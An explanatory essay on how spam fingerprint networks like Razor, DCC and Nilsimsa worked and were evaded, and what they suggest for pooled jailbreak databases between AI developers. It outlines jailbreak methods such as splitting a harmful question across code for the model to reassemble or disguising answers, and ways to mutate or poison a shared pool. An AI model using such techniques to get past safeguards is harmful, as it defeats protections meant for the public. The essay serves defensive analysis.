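# Shared spam fingerprint networks and what they teach about pooled jailbreak databases

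## What spam networks and jailbreak pools have in common

A shared spam fingerprint network lets mail systems warn each other about spam without passing the messages around. When one member receives a spam message, its software computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from the text and sends only that code to a shared database. The other members compute fingerprints for their incoming mail and check them against the database. These networks date from 1998, and the best known are Vipul's Razor and the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC).

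AI companies now exchange jailbreaks, which are prompts, or series of prompts, that get an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak pool is a collection of jailbreaks that several organisations contribute to and draw from. Leading developers have already shared "jailbreak repositories" with one another, according to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (2026), a progress report from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In both spam networks and jailbreak pools, the first member to encounter an attack shares what it has found to help protect the others.

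### Why a fingerprint can carry a warning

Each additional spam message costs the sender almost nothing, so a campaign can make money even if nearly everybody ignores it, and the obvious way to earn more is to send more. Most of the cost falls on other people. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise gross about $200 million a year worldwide.

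Spam is detectable because of its volume. A spam campaign sends nearly the same text to millions of people, while a personal letter goes to a handful of readers at most. No single recipient can see this repetition. The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) is based on the idea, stated in its *Frequently Answered Questions*, that recipients could recognise unsolicited bulk mail if they could compare their mail.

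Bulk mail is mail sent to many people in substantially identical copies, and spam is bulk mail that the recipients did not ask for. Order confirmations and mailing lists are also bulk mail, so counting copies can show that a message is bulk but not whether anyone wanted it. In DCC, each member makes that second judgement by keeping a whitelist, a local list of senders or messages to let through regardless of what the network reports.

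Comparing mail directly would mean showing private letters to strangers. Hash functions get around this. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, the hash. A cryptographic hash function has further properties, which IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* sets out: nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the input, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, and a tiny change to the input produces a radically different hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, always produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Here it is applied to one word, with and without a capital letter:

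```
Hello  185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
```

The first value comes from Analyze Math's *Hash Functions in Cybersecurity* and the second from *What Is SHA?*. The two strings match in three of their 64 positions, and chance would give about four matches. You can't tell from the hashes that the inputs were almost the same.

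For a spam network this is half good. The same input always gives the same hash, so two strangers can find out that they hold the same message without either showing it to the other. But the match works only for exact copies. Adding a full stop to the end of a sentence changes 111 of the 224 bits in an example from the Computer Science Wiki, and a spammer can easily add a full stop. Later networks therefore turned to fuzzy fingerprints, which stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone slightly alters the message. (Writers on spam also use "signature" and "checksum" for what is here a fingerprint.)

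A fingerprint does not fully hide a message, because anyone who has the text or guesses it can compute the fingerprint and check whether the database contains it. For this reason, *DCC*, the manual for the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse network, advises operators to treat the database as sensitive and to keep the fingerprints of private mail out of it.

### From report to expiry

The spam networks differ in detail, but in each of them a fingerprint goes through the same cycle: report, corroborate, publish, query, block, expire.

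A report begins when a person marks a message as spam or when a message arrives at a spam trap, an address that exists only to attract spam. The member's software computes the message's fingerprint and sends it in. O'Reilly's *Distributed Checksum Filtering* distinguishes two approaches by which mail members report. Razor's members report only what they consider spam, while DCC's members generally report all incoming mail except what their whitelists exempt, along with the number of recipients for each message.

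One report proves little, since people forget which newsletters they signed up for, so the networks combine reports from many users. DCC counts the copies of a message by adding up the recipients that its members have reported for each fingerprint. Razor predicts whether the message is spam, based on how far its users agree. It relies on users whose earlier reports the community left mostly unchallenged, as its creator explained in Haskins's *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (2005).

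The networks then publish fingerprints. Razor copies a fingerprint to its public-facing catalogue servers once confidence in it passes a threshold, and DCC servers send the fingerprints of bulk mail to neighbouring servers. A mail server that receives a new message can then compute the message's fingerprint and look it up in the network. DCC combines reporting and querying in one exchange, because the server answers each report with the current total for that fingerprint.

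The DCC member receiving a message decides whether to block it. It compares the total with a threshold it has chosen and checks its whitelist before rejecting or discarding the message. If no server answers, the mail goes through, because the designers considered losing a legitimate message worse than delivering spam.

Finally, fingerprints expire. A database that kept everything would grow without limit, so DCC servers delete old entries but keep those for bulk mail longer. Razor users can also correct an entry early by revoking it, which amounts to reporting that the message is not spam.

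The cycle protects only people whose copy of the spam arrives after the network publishes the fingerprint. The earliest recipients still get the spam, and the network helps nobody if the campaign ends before the fingerprint is published.

### Jailbreaks and safeguard classifiers

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as detailed help with a chemical weapon. A jailbreak gets around the refusal, often by disguising the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds that worked against an earlier generation of Anthropic's defences. In one, the attacker cuts a harmful question into fragments, scatters them through computer code, and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

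Some jailbreaks get a model to do one particular thing it would otherwise refuse. Universal jailbreaks work across a wide range of harmful requests, and developers worry about these most.

A second line of defence, separate from the model's own training, is a safeguard classifier, a model that screens prompts or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues' system has two stages. The first uses little compute and checks every exchange between user and model. It can wrongly flag some harmless exchanges because flagged exchanges go to a more accurate stage that uses more compute, not straight to a refusal. The classifier also evaluates each answer together with its prompt, since the question can change how an answer full of "food flavourings" should be interpreted.

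A spam network looks up each message in a list of messages that somebody has already seen, while a classifier can assess text that is entirely new. But the classifier learns from examples, and a jailbreak pool could supply some of them.

Both methods produce false positives, which are legitimate messages or prompts that a filter wrongly blocks. DCC's manual uses the term more narrowly, for mail that the network wrongly counts as bulk, which excludes a newsletter blocked because its reader forgot to whitelist it. On real traffic, the two-stage classifier flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about one in 2,000, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%. Those figures include any harmful requests that the classifiers rightly caught, so they are upper limits on the false positive rates.

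Anthropic faced this trade-off in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way to make its new model, Claude Fable 5, point out software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, partly by design. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign as a "safety margin", whereas DCC delivers mail when in doubt.

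### What a company can put in a pool

An entry in a spam database consists of a fingerprint and one or two numbers, while an entry in a jailbreak pool could take several forms. These forms differ in how useful they are to the recipient and how dangerous they would be if an attacker obtained them.

Sharing the full prompt is the most direct option. Another company can test it on its own models the same day, but a criminal who gets hold of it can use it just as quickly. A transcript also includes the model's answer, which lets the recipient judge how much harm the jailbreak does, but that answer may contain dangerous information. A prompt that came from a customer rather than a hired tester may also contain personal data.

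A company could instead describe the technique in general terms, such as splitting the question up, hiding it in code and having the model reassemble it. Engineers elsewhere can write their own examples from that description, but software cannot match incoming prompts against it directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, propose a similar approach for outside researchers, who would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but could publish a high-level account after a fix or a reasonable delay. They want companies to share more than that with each other, including datasets for training classifiers.

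Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, designed a fingerprint for attack prompts at Microsoft, where privacy rules stop the company's separate AI services from sharing users' prompts with each other. Their software first removes names, account numbers and other personal details. It then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and reduces each number to a single bit (1 if it is positive, 0 otherwise). Finally, it flips some bits at random to make the prompt even harder to reconstruct. Another service can compare two fingerprints by counting the bits that differ. Like the spam networks' fingerprints, these are fuzzy, but they are based on a message's meaning rather than its characters. A service that receives a fingerprint can search its logs for similar attacks, but it cannot test the attack on its own model because it cannot read the prompt.

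An entry in any form could carry a severity grade. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4 that accounts for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A technique scores zero for ease of obtaining if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is public. A leak from a pool could therefore make the pool's own entries more severe.

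### Mutation, poisoning and weak incentives

Three kinds of failure troubled the spam networks, and each has a plausible counterpart in a jailbreak pool.

A mutation attack alters each copy of a message or prompt so that it no longer matches the stored fingerprint. Spammers did this with hash busters, random text added to a message to change its fingerprint. By 2004, Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues described spammers in *P2P-Based Collaborative Spam Detection and Filtering* as familiar with how filters worked and skilled at disguising their mail. An attacker can reword a jailbreak just as freely, but the disguise can make the model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that fragment the question and obscure the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.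 Spammers rarely face this problem, because readers can still understand an advertisement with random text at the bottom. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Poisoning is putting false or misleading entries into a shared database or training data. DCC's manual gives the example of a user, angry about a message, who reports it a million times or sends one report claiming a million recipients. The manual treats this as a minor problem because DCC claims only that mail is bulk, and every member has to whitelist the bulk mail it wants. A false report can do more harm in a network that labels messages as spam. In a jailbreak pool, a false entry could also affect how other prompts are classified. If a company trains a classifier on the pool, harmless prompts labeled "jailbreak" may cause it to block similar harmless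 prompts, and jailbreaks labeled "harmless" may cause it to let similar ones pass.

Weak incentives are the third failure. A member who reports a spam message has already received it, so the report mostly helps other people. Any member can therefore decide to free-ride, using the shared database without contributing to it. AI companies have further reasons to hold back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names three fears that quickly erode the value of sharing: regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add reputation, because developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. A company that contributes a jailbreak of its own model admits a flaw in its product, which a mail administrator doesn't do by reporting spam.

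The difference in membership alone could make these failures, and the remedies that worked for spam, more or less likely to carry over to jailbreak pools. By 2005 more than a million people were reporting spam to Razor, and its operators could not have known most of them. The Frontier Model Forum began its exchange with six companies. Six known firms leave less room for an anonymous saboteur than a million strangers do, but they are competitors, and each has more to lose by being the first to share.

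## 1998 to 2002: from exact copies to counts of near-copies

### Exact fingerprints on the Exim mailing list

In January 1998 the European networking bodies TERENA and RIPE held an informal session on spam. Martin Hamilton of Loughborough University suggested that mail servers should hash the messages they handle, and got mostly blank looks. The next day Hamilton (1998) proposed the idea in *Hypermail and exim*, a post to the mailing list for Exim, a mail server program. Each server would compute a hash of the message body with MD5, an early cryptographic hash function, and add it as a header. If too many messages with the same hash came through within a set time, the server could slow them down. Nobody would have to read the mail, which Hamilton thought would partly avoid the legal and ethical problems of filtering it.

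Hamilton described the mutation attack before he had written any code. He expected spammers to "quickly retaliate" by putting something into the body that differed in every copy, such as a hash of the date. The scheme would make spamming only a little harder.

Another subscriber replied the same day, asking what would happen to a large mailing list, which also sends the same text many times. Hamilton (1998), in *Anti Spam*, answered that a server should count a list message once, when it arrives from outside, and ignore the copies that the list software then sends out. He was not sure this was practical. It would help only on the list's own server, since a big provider with thousands of subscribers to the list would still receive thousands of identical messages from outside.

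Hamilton also argued that the hashing had to come with the mail server software, because fewer people would use anything they had to install separately. Within a week he had an experimental patch for Exim, with a warning that anyone who ran it on a production system would have to be "stupid, crazy, or both". Under the existing standard, only the sender's own software could add the MD5 header, so the scheme would have needed new software on a very large number of desktops. In March, an Internet-Draft by Hamilton (1998), *The Content-MD5-Origin*, proposed letting the servers along the way add it too and use the hash as a key into a database of duplicate or unwanted messages. Under the draft, servers would recompute any hash that arrived with a message, because a spammer could attach a false one that was different every time.

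These proposals concerned what one server could detect in its own traffic. By the end of 1999, subscribers to the Exim list were discussing a database that many people could consult. One, who signed as nbecker, proposed a site to attract spam and keep a hash of each message. Morley (1999), in *Anti-spam that actually works*, replied that he had tried this earlier in the year. He had hidden invented addresses in web pages, inside comments that browsers don't display, and they soon drew a large amount of spam. His software stored an MD5 hash of each message in a database, and any of his users could add a one-line rule that deleted incoming mail with a matching hash.

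Morley had already taken a small step away from exact copies. He left out the headers, converted the body to lower case and ignored every character that was not a letter or a digit. Applied to three invented messages, his rule gives:

```
Make MONEY fast!!!             makemoneyfast
make money, fast               makemoneyfast
Make money fast! (ref 48213)   makemoneyfastref48213
```

The first two produce the same hash and the third does not. Spammers were doing this by late 1999. Morley reported that much of the spam he saw had a unique number in the first or last couple of lines. Leaving those lines out of the hash seemed to work for most of it. He had also thought of hashing only dictionary words, which would remove random strings but not random words. Every such fix makes the fingerprint depend on less of the message, so two unrelated messages are more likely to share one.

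His other difficulty was that the database helped only when a spam message reached one of the invented addresses before it reached a real user, which didn't happen often. Morley suggested adding many more of these addresses, spread over several providers. nbecker (1999) suggested delaying all mail slightly so that more duplicates would turn up before delivery.

### The first Razor

Vipul Ved Prakash met the same problem at Sense/Net, one of India's first private internet service providers, which he co-founded after leaving Delhi University in 1997. His customers paid for their connections by the minute and complained about spending that time deleting spam, according to Innovators Under 35's *Vipul Ved Prakash* (2003). He was also interested in cryptography and in systems that give people reputations, and he told Haskins that spam seemed the perfect test for a reputation system. Cloudmark,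 the company he later co-founded, dates the first prototype of Vipul's Razor to 1998, when he released it as open-source software.

By late 2001 Razor's fingerprint was a 20-character SHA hash of the message, according to a description from its web page that Slashdot reproduced. A user's reporting program, or a spam trap, sent this hash to the nearest catalogue server, which stored it and passed it on to other trusted servers. Morley's experimental database had drawn only on his own traps, whereas any Razor user could report spam and warn all the others.

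A reader who worked at a provider in Ottawa said on Slashdot that the company had used Razor for two weeks to stop most of its incoming spam, and that Razor had not yet marked any legitimate mail. The lack of false positives is easy to believe, but it isn't much evidence about Razor in particular, because with exact hashes a legitimate message can match only if somebody has reported that very message. The share of spam Razor stopped depended on how many spammers were still sending identical copies.

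In 2001 a sudden rise in use pushed the first version to its limits, and Prakash began to design a second one.

### Hall's sublists

On 18 December 1998, while Razor was new, AT&T filed a provisional patent application for a way to defeat filters of this kind, invented by its researcher Robert J. Hall. AT&T received the patent on 4 November 2003, The Register (2003) reported. By then the technique was common among spammers, according to Internet News' *AT&T Awarded Patent for Filter Evasion Method* (2003), and AT&T said it did not intend to use it to get past filters.

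Hall's *System and method for counteracting message filtering* calls this method list splitting. The spammer writes m versions of the message that mean the same but are not identical, randomly assigns each address on the list to one of m sublists, and sends each sublist a different version. A report about one version then does nothing to stop the others.

A simple model, cruder than Hall's own, shows how much this gains. Suppose the spammer has N addresses, and the network blocks a version after T copies of it have arrived. T covers the whole delay while somebody reads the message, reports it and waits for the network to publish the fingerprint. Each version goes to N/m addresses. If that is more than T, then T copies get through and the network stops the rest. If it is T or fewer, all of them get through. Adding up the m versions gives

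```
messages delivered = min(N, m × T)
```

With a list of one million addresses and a network that reacts after 100 copies:

| Versions (m) | Copies sent of each version | Copies delivered of each version | Total delivered | Share of the list |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

In the last row the network still identifies every version, as designed, but by then the spammer has no copies left to send. The network becomes useless when the spammer uses N/T versions, here 10,000.

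A spammer can use software to generate 10,000 messages instead of writing each one by hand. In Hall's method, the spammer writes two paraphrases of each of k paragraphs in the advertisement. Software then generates every combination of one paraphrase from each pair, which gives 2 to the power k versions. In his example, one paraphrase has a woman in Maine testify that her looks improved and several thousand dollars a day arrived in her mailbox. The other has a man in Montana whose extra money let him pursue his childhood dreams. The two share hardly a word but serve the spammer equally well. Fourteen such pairs give 16,384 versions, enough for the last row of the table.

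The defenders could try to react faster. If they cut T from 100 copies to 10, the spammer needs 100,000 versions instead of 10,000. That takes three more pairs of paragraphs, since 17 pairs provide 131,072 versions. The spammer can also raise T by sending faster, because more copies go out before the network can publish anything.

Hall's own calculation concerns the number of people who have to report. Suppose that A of the L people on the list report spam, and that one report is enough to block a version at once. A version goes to L/m people. The chance that a given recipient does not report is 1 − A/L, so the chance that none of that version's recipients reports it is (1 − A/L) to the power L/m. For the network to catch the whole campaign, every one of the m versions needs at least one reporter. Setting the probability of this to p and solving for A gives Hall's formula:

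```
A = L × (1 − (1 − p^(1/m))^(m/L))
```

On a list of a million people, an even chance of catching all of 100 versions takes about 500 reporters. For 10,000 versions it takes about 91,000, or 9% of the list, so a hundred times as many versions require more than 180 times as many reporters. The formula makes the defenders' task look easier than it is because it ignores the delay, T. But catching every version is a strict standard, since a network that misses a few of 10,000 has still stopped most of the campaign.

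Hall found the same kind of growth in a filter that needs no network. A user can hand out several addresses that lead to one mailbox and delete any message that arrives twice, since friends will write to only one address. If a spammer splits the mailing list and sends each part a different version, the number of addresses the user needs grows faster than the number of versions.

Some internet providers reportedly looked instead for any message that reached more than a set fraction of their customers, and had a person examine it. If the fraction is 1%, a spammer can stay below it by using more than 100 versions of the message. The provider can't lower the fraction very far, because some legitimate messages also go to moderately large groups.

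Hall acknowledged that all of this holds only if the filter cannot link the versions to one another. Extra spaces, different capitals or a new banner might not fool a good detector. Paraphrased paragraphs are harder to detect, but two versions drawn at random from 14 pairs will share about seven paragraphs, and a detector could look for large overlaps. Hall proposed writing twice as many pairs as necessary and sending only combinations that differ widely.

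He concluded that the spammer had a powerful advantage and that researchers should stop pursuing duplicate detection. He recommended cryptographic methods and his own scheme, in which correspondents use separate email channels. He also objected that shared databases let strangers decide what counts as spam for you, and that someone with a political motive could report messages to suppress them. DCC's designers kept duplicate detection but built a detector that ignores many of the differences between versions of a message, and they let recipients decide what is spam.

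### What DCC counts

Paul Vixie came up with the idea for DCC, and Vernon Schryver's company, Rhyolite Software, developed the software. Schryver had been rejecting spam on a corporate firewall since 1997 by fuzzily matching message bodies. He started writing DCC in 2000, and mail systems have used it since the winter of 2000 to 2001, according to *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*, the project's overview page.

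When a message arrives, the receiving system's DCC software, the client, computes several fingerprints. Some come from the envelope and headers, such as the sender's network address and the "From" line. Three come from the text of the message:

- Body is a hash of the text with the white space left out. Extra spaces don't change it, but any other alteration does.
- Fuz1 is a hash of the text after a filter has removed parts of it that tend to vary between copies of the same mailing.
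- Fuz2 is a hash of the text after a different filter.

The copy of DCC's definitions in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, shows that Fuz1 and Fuz2 are ordinary MD5 hashes. Their fuzziness comes entirely from filtering the message before hashing it. Two messages that differ only in what the filter removes get the same fingerprint, but any other difference produces an entirely different one. The server can therefore look for exact matches, which is quick, instead of measuring how similar two messages are. Morley's experiment had worked on the same principle with a simpler filter.

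The filters remove many hash busters and many of the personal touches in bulk mail, such as a recipient's name. They are meant to ignore only differences that don't affect the meaning. Very short messages get no Fuz1 or Fuz2 checksum, because too little text would be left to identify them.

In Hall's arithmetic, the filter reduces m. If 10,000 versions differ only in the greeting and a line of random characters, and the filter removes both, all the versions have the same fingerprint, and the network blocks it after 100 copies instead of letting a million through. The filter doesn't help with Hall's paraphrases. The messages about the woman in Maine and the man in Montana share almost no text, so removing their differences would leave almost nothing to hash.

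Spammers could also study the filters and vary whatever the filters kept, so Schryver's company had to keep changing them, and had done so several times since 2000. Each change helps only those who install it, since a client with an old filter still computes the old fingerprints. Years later, DCC's *Frequently Answered Questions* said that Linux distributors were still offering packages from 2005 that detected bulk mail less well.

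### From one recipient to MANY

Each report includes the message's number of recipients, and the server replies with its updated totals. If the total for a Fuz1 fingerprint was 409 and the message has three recipients, the server returns 412. The exchange takes two packets of about 150 bytes.

The client then writes the totals into the header of the message. An invented example:

```
X-DCC-Example-Metrics: mail.example.org 1234; bulk Body=3 Fuz1=412 Fuz2=398
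```

The Body total suggests that nobody else has received this exact text. The fuzzy totals show that about 400 other people have received something very similar, as would happen if every copy of a mailing contained a hash buster. Fuz1 and Fuz2 can give different totals because their filters remove different things.

The totals are estimates because a report can be counted twice. If the server's answer is lost, the client sends its report again, and a transaction number lets the server recognise the repeat. But if the client resends the report to a different server, that server counts it as another copy. Such errors matter little for distinguishing a message sent to three people from one sent to thousands.

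A client that is already certain that a message is bulk can report MANY instead of a number. MANY is the largest value that fits in the database field, and it stands for millions of recipients. A total can reach MANY through millions of separate reports or through a single report, whether or not that report is true.

An honest report of MANY usually comes from a spam trap. DCC's operators could use an ordinary name such as "user1" that had never belonged to anybody, since spammers guess such names. They could also hide an address in a web page, as Morley had, or take over the mailbox of an account that had been closed for many months. A trap whose address is one letter away from a real one may receive legitimate mail that was misaddressed, so it is best to reject what arrives there and alert the sender to the mistake. A trap whose address is a long string of random letters and digits is unlikely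 to receive such mail, so it can accept everything.

A trap affects the count more than an extra reporter does. An ordinary count needs many copies before the total means anything, but one copy sent to a trap raises the total to MANY at once. A spammer with 10,000 versions therefore needs most of them to miss every trap. At 100 copies per version, that may be realistic if one in 10,000 addresses on the list is a trap, since each version then has only about a 1% chance of reaching one. If one in 100 is a trap, about 63% of versions will reach one, though some of their copies will already have arrived elsewhere.

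### Sharing, forgetting and failing

Small mail systems send their reports to public DCC servers, and systems with more than 100,000 messages a day are supposed to run their own. The servers send totals to their neighbours, which pass them on, a process DCC's documentation calls flooding. A server with only one neighbour still eventually receives information about all the bulk mail in the network. With more neighbours, the information arrives sooner and the network stays connected when a server fails, so DCC's operators recommend about four. The same report can arrive by several routes, so each server has its own number, which lets the others discard duplicates.

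Servers pass on only totals of 10 or more. This greatly reduces traffic and keeps private mail out of the exchange, since a letter to one person never reaches that total. But the rule can miss spam that is spread thinly. If a version of a spam message reaches 50 servers with nine recipients at each, 450 people have received it and no server has passed on a count. Fuzzy fingerprints narrow this gap by adding together the totals of similar versions. Traps narrow it further because they assign a count of MANY, which is far above 10, so servers send it straight to their neighbours.

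The expiry of old entries also corrects most mistakes. Someone who wrongly reports a private message as MANY can have the entry deleted, but DCC's operators consider it not worth the trouble. Unless somebody sends the same text again, nobody will query that fingerprint and the entry will expire.

Each client sets its own thresholds for acting on a total. A cautious administrator can mark mail without rejecting any, and individual users can have their own thresholds. The totals for the text are the ones to use, because a total for the sender's network address counts everything sent from there. One recipient who reports one message as spam can therefore push the address total to MANY for all of a provider's legitimate mail.

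SpamAssassin, a filter that combines the results of many tests, sets its default DCC threshold at 999,999, the number it uses for MANY. According to its documentation, nearly all DCC clients report their mail automatically, so lower totals are easy to reach. At this setting, gradual counting hardly matters. A campaign of a million identical messages would barely reach the threshold even if every recipient's system took part, and a campaign split into different versions would fall far short. SpamAssassin users who keep the default therefore depend largely on traps and on other people who were already certain the message was spam.

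A client waits at most about 16 seconds for a server's answer. If none comes, it delivers the mail unchecked and stops querying that server for a while so that later messages aren't delayed. If the DCC program crashes, the mail server program Sendmail waits about 30 seconds and then delivers the mail. An attacker who knocks out the servers therefore gets more spam delivered but can't stop legitimate mail.

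### Why DCC leaves the word "spam" to its users

DCC's servers only count copies of messages. Its members decide which bulk mail is spam because, according to DCC's manual, only they know what they asked for. One person may have subscribed to a newsletter that another receives because somebody sold their address, so a server that applied one label for everyone would be wrong about one of them.

This was the objection to Hamilton's scheme in 1998. DCC's whitelists address it, but maintaining them takes considerable work. Even empty test messages count as bulk, because their text is the same whoever sends them. Some providers sent so many automatic replies thanking people for reporting spam that DCC correctly counted those replies as bulk.

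A whitelist entry can specify a network address, a sender or some other header. Anyone can forge a "From" line. A network address is practically impossible to forge, but a message relayed through an intermediate server arrives with that server's address instead of the original one. DCC therefore lets users mark a characteristic as half good, and it whitelists a message that has two of these. The software compares most entries as fingerprints, so users can't ordinarily write patterns such as "everything from this company".

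The division of labour also affects how to read claims about DCC's accuracy. The project's overview page gives the example that if 80% of mail is spam and DCC finds that 70% of mail is spam, it detects 88% of spam. This calculation assumes that the 80% figure is correct and that everything DCC flags is spam. A flagged newsletter that a reader wanted but had not whitelisted would therefore raise the calculated detection rate, even though flagging it was a mistake for that reader.

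Counting would work less well for jailbreaks than for spam. Someone who wants a model's help with one dangerous task may need a jailbreak to work only once, and its count would then be 1, the same as a private email's. A high count would not prove much either, since thousands of people may paste the same harmless prompt from a website. Companies that pool jailbreaks could borrow DCC's filters, traps and local thresholds, but they would need evidence other than volume to justify adding a prompt to the database.

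For mail, leaving the judgement to recipients can work even when two people at the same company disagree about a message, but it takes some effort. The protocol between mail servers does not let the receiving server accept a message's text for one recipient and reject it for another. If Anna has whitelisted a newsletter and Ben has not, the DCC client can accept the message for both and discard Ben's copy, but then the sender never learns that Ben did not get it. Alternatively, the client can temporarily refuse one of the recipients before the text arrives, so that the sender's server has to try again with a separate delivery. This second option can take as many deliveries as there are recipients, and DCC uses it unless all of them have agreed to the first.

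## 2001 to 2008: fuzzy fingerprints tested against altered messages

DCC's fuzzy fingerprints stop matching as soon as two copies differ in something its filters don't remove. In 2001, the operator of an anonymous mail-forwarding service called cmeclax proposed Nilsimsa, which gives similar messages similar fingerprints. Software measures how much two fingerprints differ, so it can catch alterations nobody planned for. But somebody has to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match, and the choice affects how much spam gets through and how much legitimate mail the network blocks.

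### How Nilsimsa works

In 2004, Damiani, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues, in *An Open Digest-based Technique for Spam Detection*, described a modified version of Nilsimsa and tested it against altered messages. (They call the fingerprint a digest.) Their version works as follows:

1. A window five characters wide moves along the text, one character at a time.
2. At each position, the software forms trigrams, which are groups of three characters from the window. The characters need not be adjacent, so the window "cheap" gives "eap" but also "cep".
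3. A hash function assigns each trigram to one of 256 counters, and the software adds 1 to that counter.
4. At the end of the message, the software divides each counter by its average value in a large collection of mail.
5. Each counter becomes one bit, which is 1 if the result is above the median of all the counters and 0 otherwise. The fingerprint is these 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

The original Nilsimsa compared each counter with the mean. Damiani and colleagues switched to the median because the mean made the fingerprint too easy to attack. An example with eight counters, leaving out step 4, shows the difference. An attacker adds text that raises only the first counter, by 40:

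```
          counters                  bits (mean)   bits (median)
before     1  2  3  4  6  7  8  9   00001111      00001111
after     41  2  3  4  6  7  8  9   10000000      10000111
```

The mean doubles from 5 to 10, and five of the eight bits change. The median rises only from 5 to 6.5, and two bits change.

The software compares two fingerprints by counting the positions where their bits agree and subtracting 128. Identical fingerprints score 128, while two random ones score about 0 because they agree at about half the positions. The counters don't record where in the message a trigram occurred, so a spammer gains almost nothing by reordering the paragraphs.

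### How similar is similar enough

Nilsimsa's designer proposed treating two messages as the same if they scored above 24. Damiani and colleagues thought this would match too many unrelated messages and proposed 54. Their calculation treats each comparison of two bits as the toss of a fair coin. The number of agreeing bits then has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 8 (half the square root of 256), which gives:

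| Threshold | Standard deviations above the mean | Chance that two unrelated messages match | Accidental matches among a million stored fingerprints |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | about 1,350 |
| 54 | 6.75 | 7.39 × 10⁻¹² | about 0.000007 |

The paper gives a probability of 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ for the threshold of 24, which would mean 135 accidental matches. This seems to be an error, since three standard deviations correspond to a probability ten times as high.

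With either figure, a threshold of 24 would not work for a large database, because every legitimate message would match many stored spam messages by accident. At 54, only about one legitimate message in 135,000 would match anything, within the limit of one in 100,000 that Damiani and colleagues had set. They also tested the threshold on 2,500 legitimate messages from a Usenet newsgroup and 2,500 spam messages and found no false positives.

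### Four ways to alter a message

Damiani and colleagues assumed that spammers were technically competent and would study the filter. They altered spam in four ways and measured how far the score fell:

| Alteration | Example | Result at a threshold of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters at the end | a hash buster | Still matched with random text 2.5 times as long as the message |
| Synonyms from a thesaurus | "vanish" for "disappear" | Still matched with 20% of the text replaced |
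| Look-alike characters | "s3cur1ty" for "security" | Matched until about 20% of the characters had changed |
| Aimed addition | text designed to change particular bits | Stopped matching after about 10% extra text |

Substituting look-alike characters alters a fingerprint more than substituting synonyms, because each character belongs to many trigrams. By the paper's count, five scattered character substitutions change 120 trigrams, while replacing a five-letter word changes only 66. Damiani and colleagues were not worried, because a message with a fifth of its characters replaced is hard to read.

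They stopped at 20% for synonyms because a thesaurus rarely offers enough substitutes to change more without changing the meaning. That limit was reasonable for software that swaps single words, but it doesn't cover Hall's sublists, for which the spammer writes entirely different paragraphs. A language model can now reword a whole message without anyone writing the alternatives.

In an aimed addition, the attacker finds the counters that are low in the original message. Software then adds characters to the end of the message one at a time, always choosing the character that raises those counters most. As each counter rises past the median, its bit changes from 0 to 1. Damiani and colleagues estimated that this was 20 times as efficient as adding random text. The addition also leaves the advertisement unchanged, so the reader sees only a short line of nonsense below it.

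The attacker needs to know which trigrams increment which counters, and can work this out because Nilsimsa's hash function is public. Damiani and colleagues therefore computed several fingerprints for each message, each with a different hash function. When they added text chosen to defeat the fingerprint from Nilsimsa's standard function, a second fingerprint based on MD5 still matched, even with more than twice the text needed to defeat the first.

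They considered choosing a new secret number for each comparison, which would make the counters unpredictable. But the network then couldn't compute and store fingerprints in advance, so they settled on a fixed set of functions that every member knows. The database stores one fingerprint per function for each spam message, and a mail server picks two functions at random for each message it checks.

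This makes the attack harder, but it can still partly succeed. Suppose the network has ten functions, the attacker has defeated five, and a match on either of the two chosen functions is enough to block the message. The server picks two defeated functions in a quarter of its checks (½ × ½), so a quarter of the copies get through, which is a good result for a spammer with a million addresses. To do better, the attacker has to add text aimed at more of the functions, which makes the message longer.

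### More random text, and a different conclusion

Damiani and colleagues stopped their test at 250% added random text, which they considered far more than spammers normally added. Sarafijanovic, Perez and Le Boudec (2008), in *Improving Digest-Based Collaborative Spam Detection*, repeated the test and continued to 800%. They took 20 spam messages and compared two copies of each, with different random text added at the end. Their results closely followed the earlier ones up to 250%. Just beyond that, the average score fell below 54 and the fingerprints began to fail. Spammers can easily add more random text than the earlier test covered.

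The slow decline fits the way Nilsimsa counts. Random text adds roughly the same amount to every counter, so the pattern of the original message still shows at first. But the amounts are never exactly equal, and they differ between the two copies. With enough random text, these chance differences determine which counters end up above the median.

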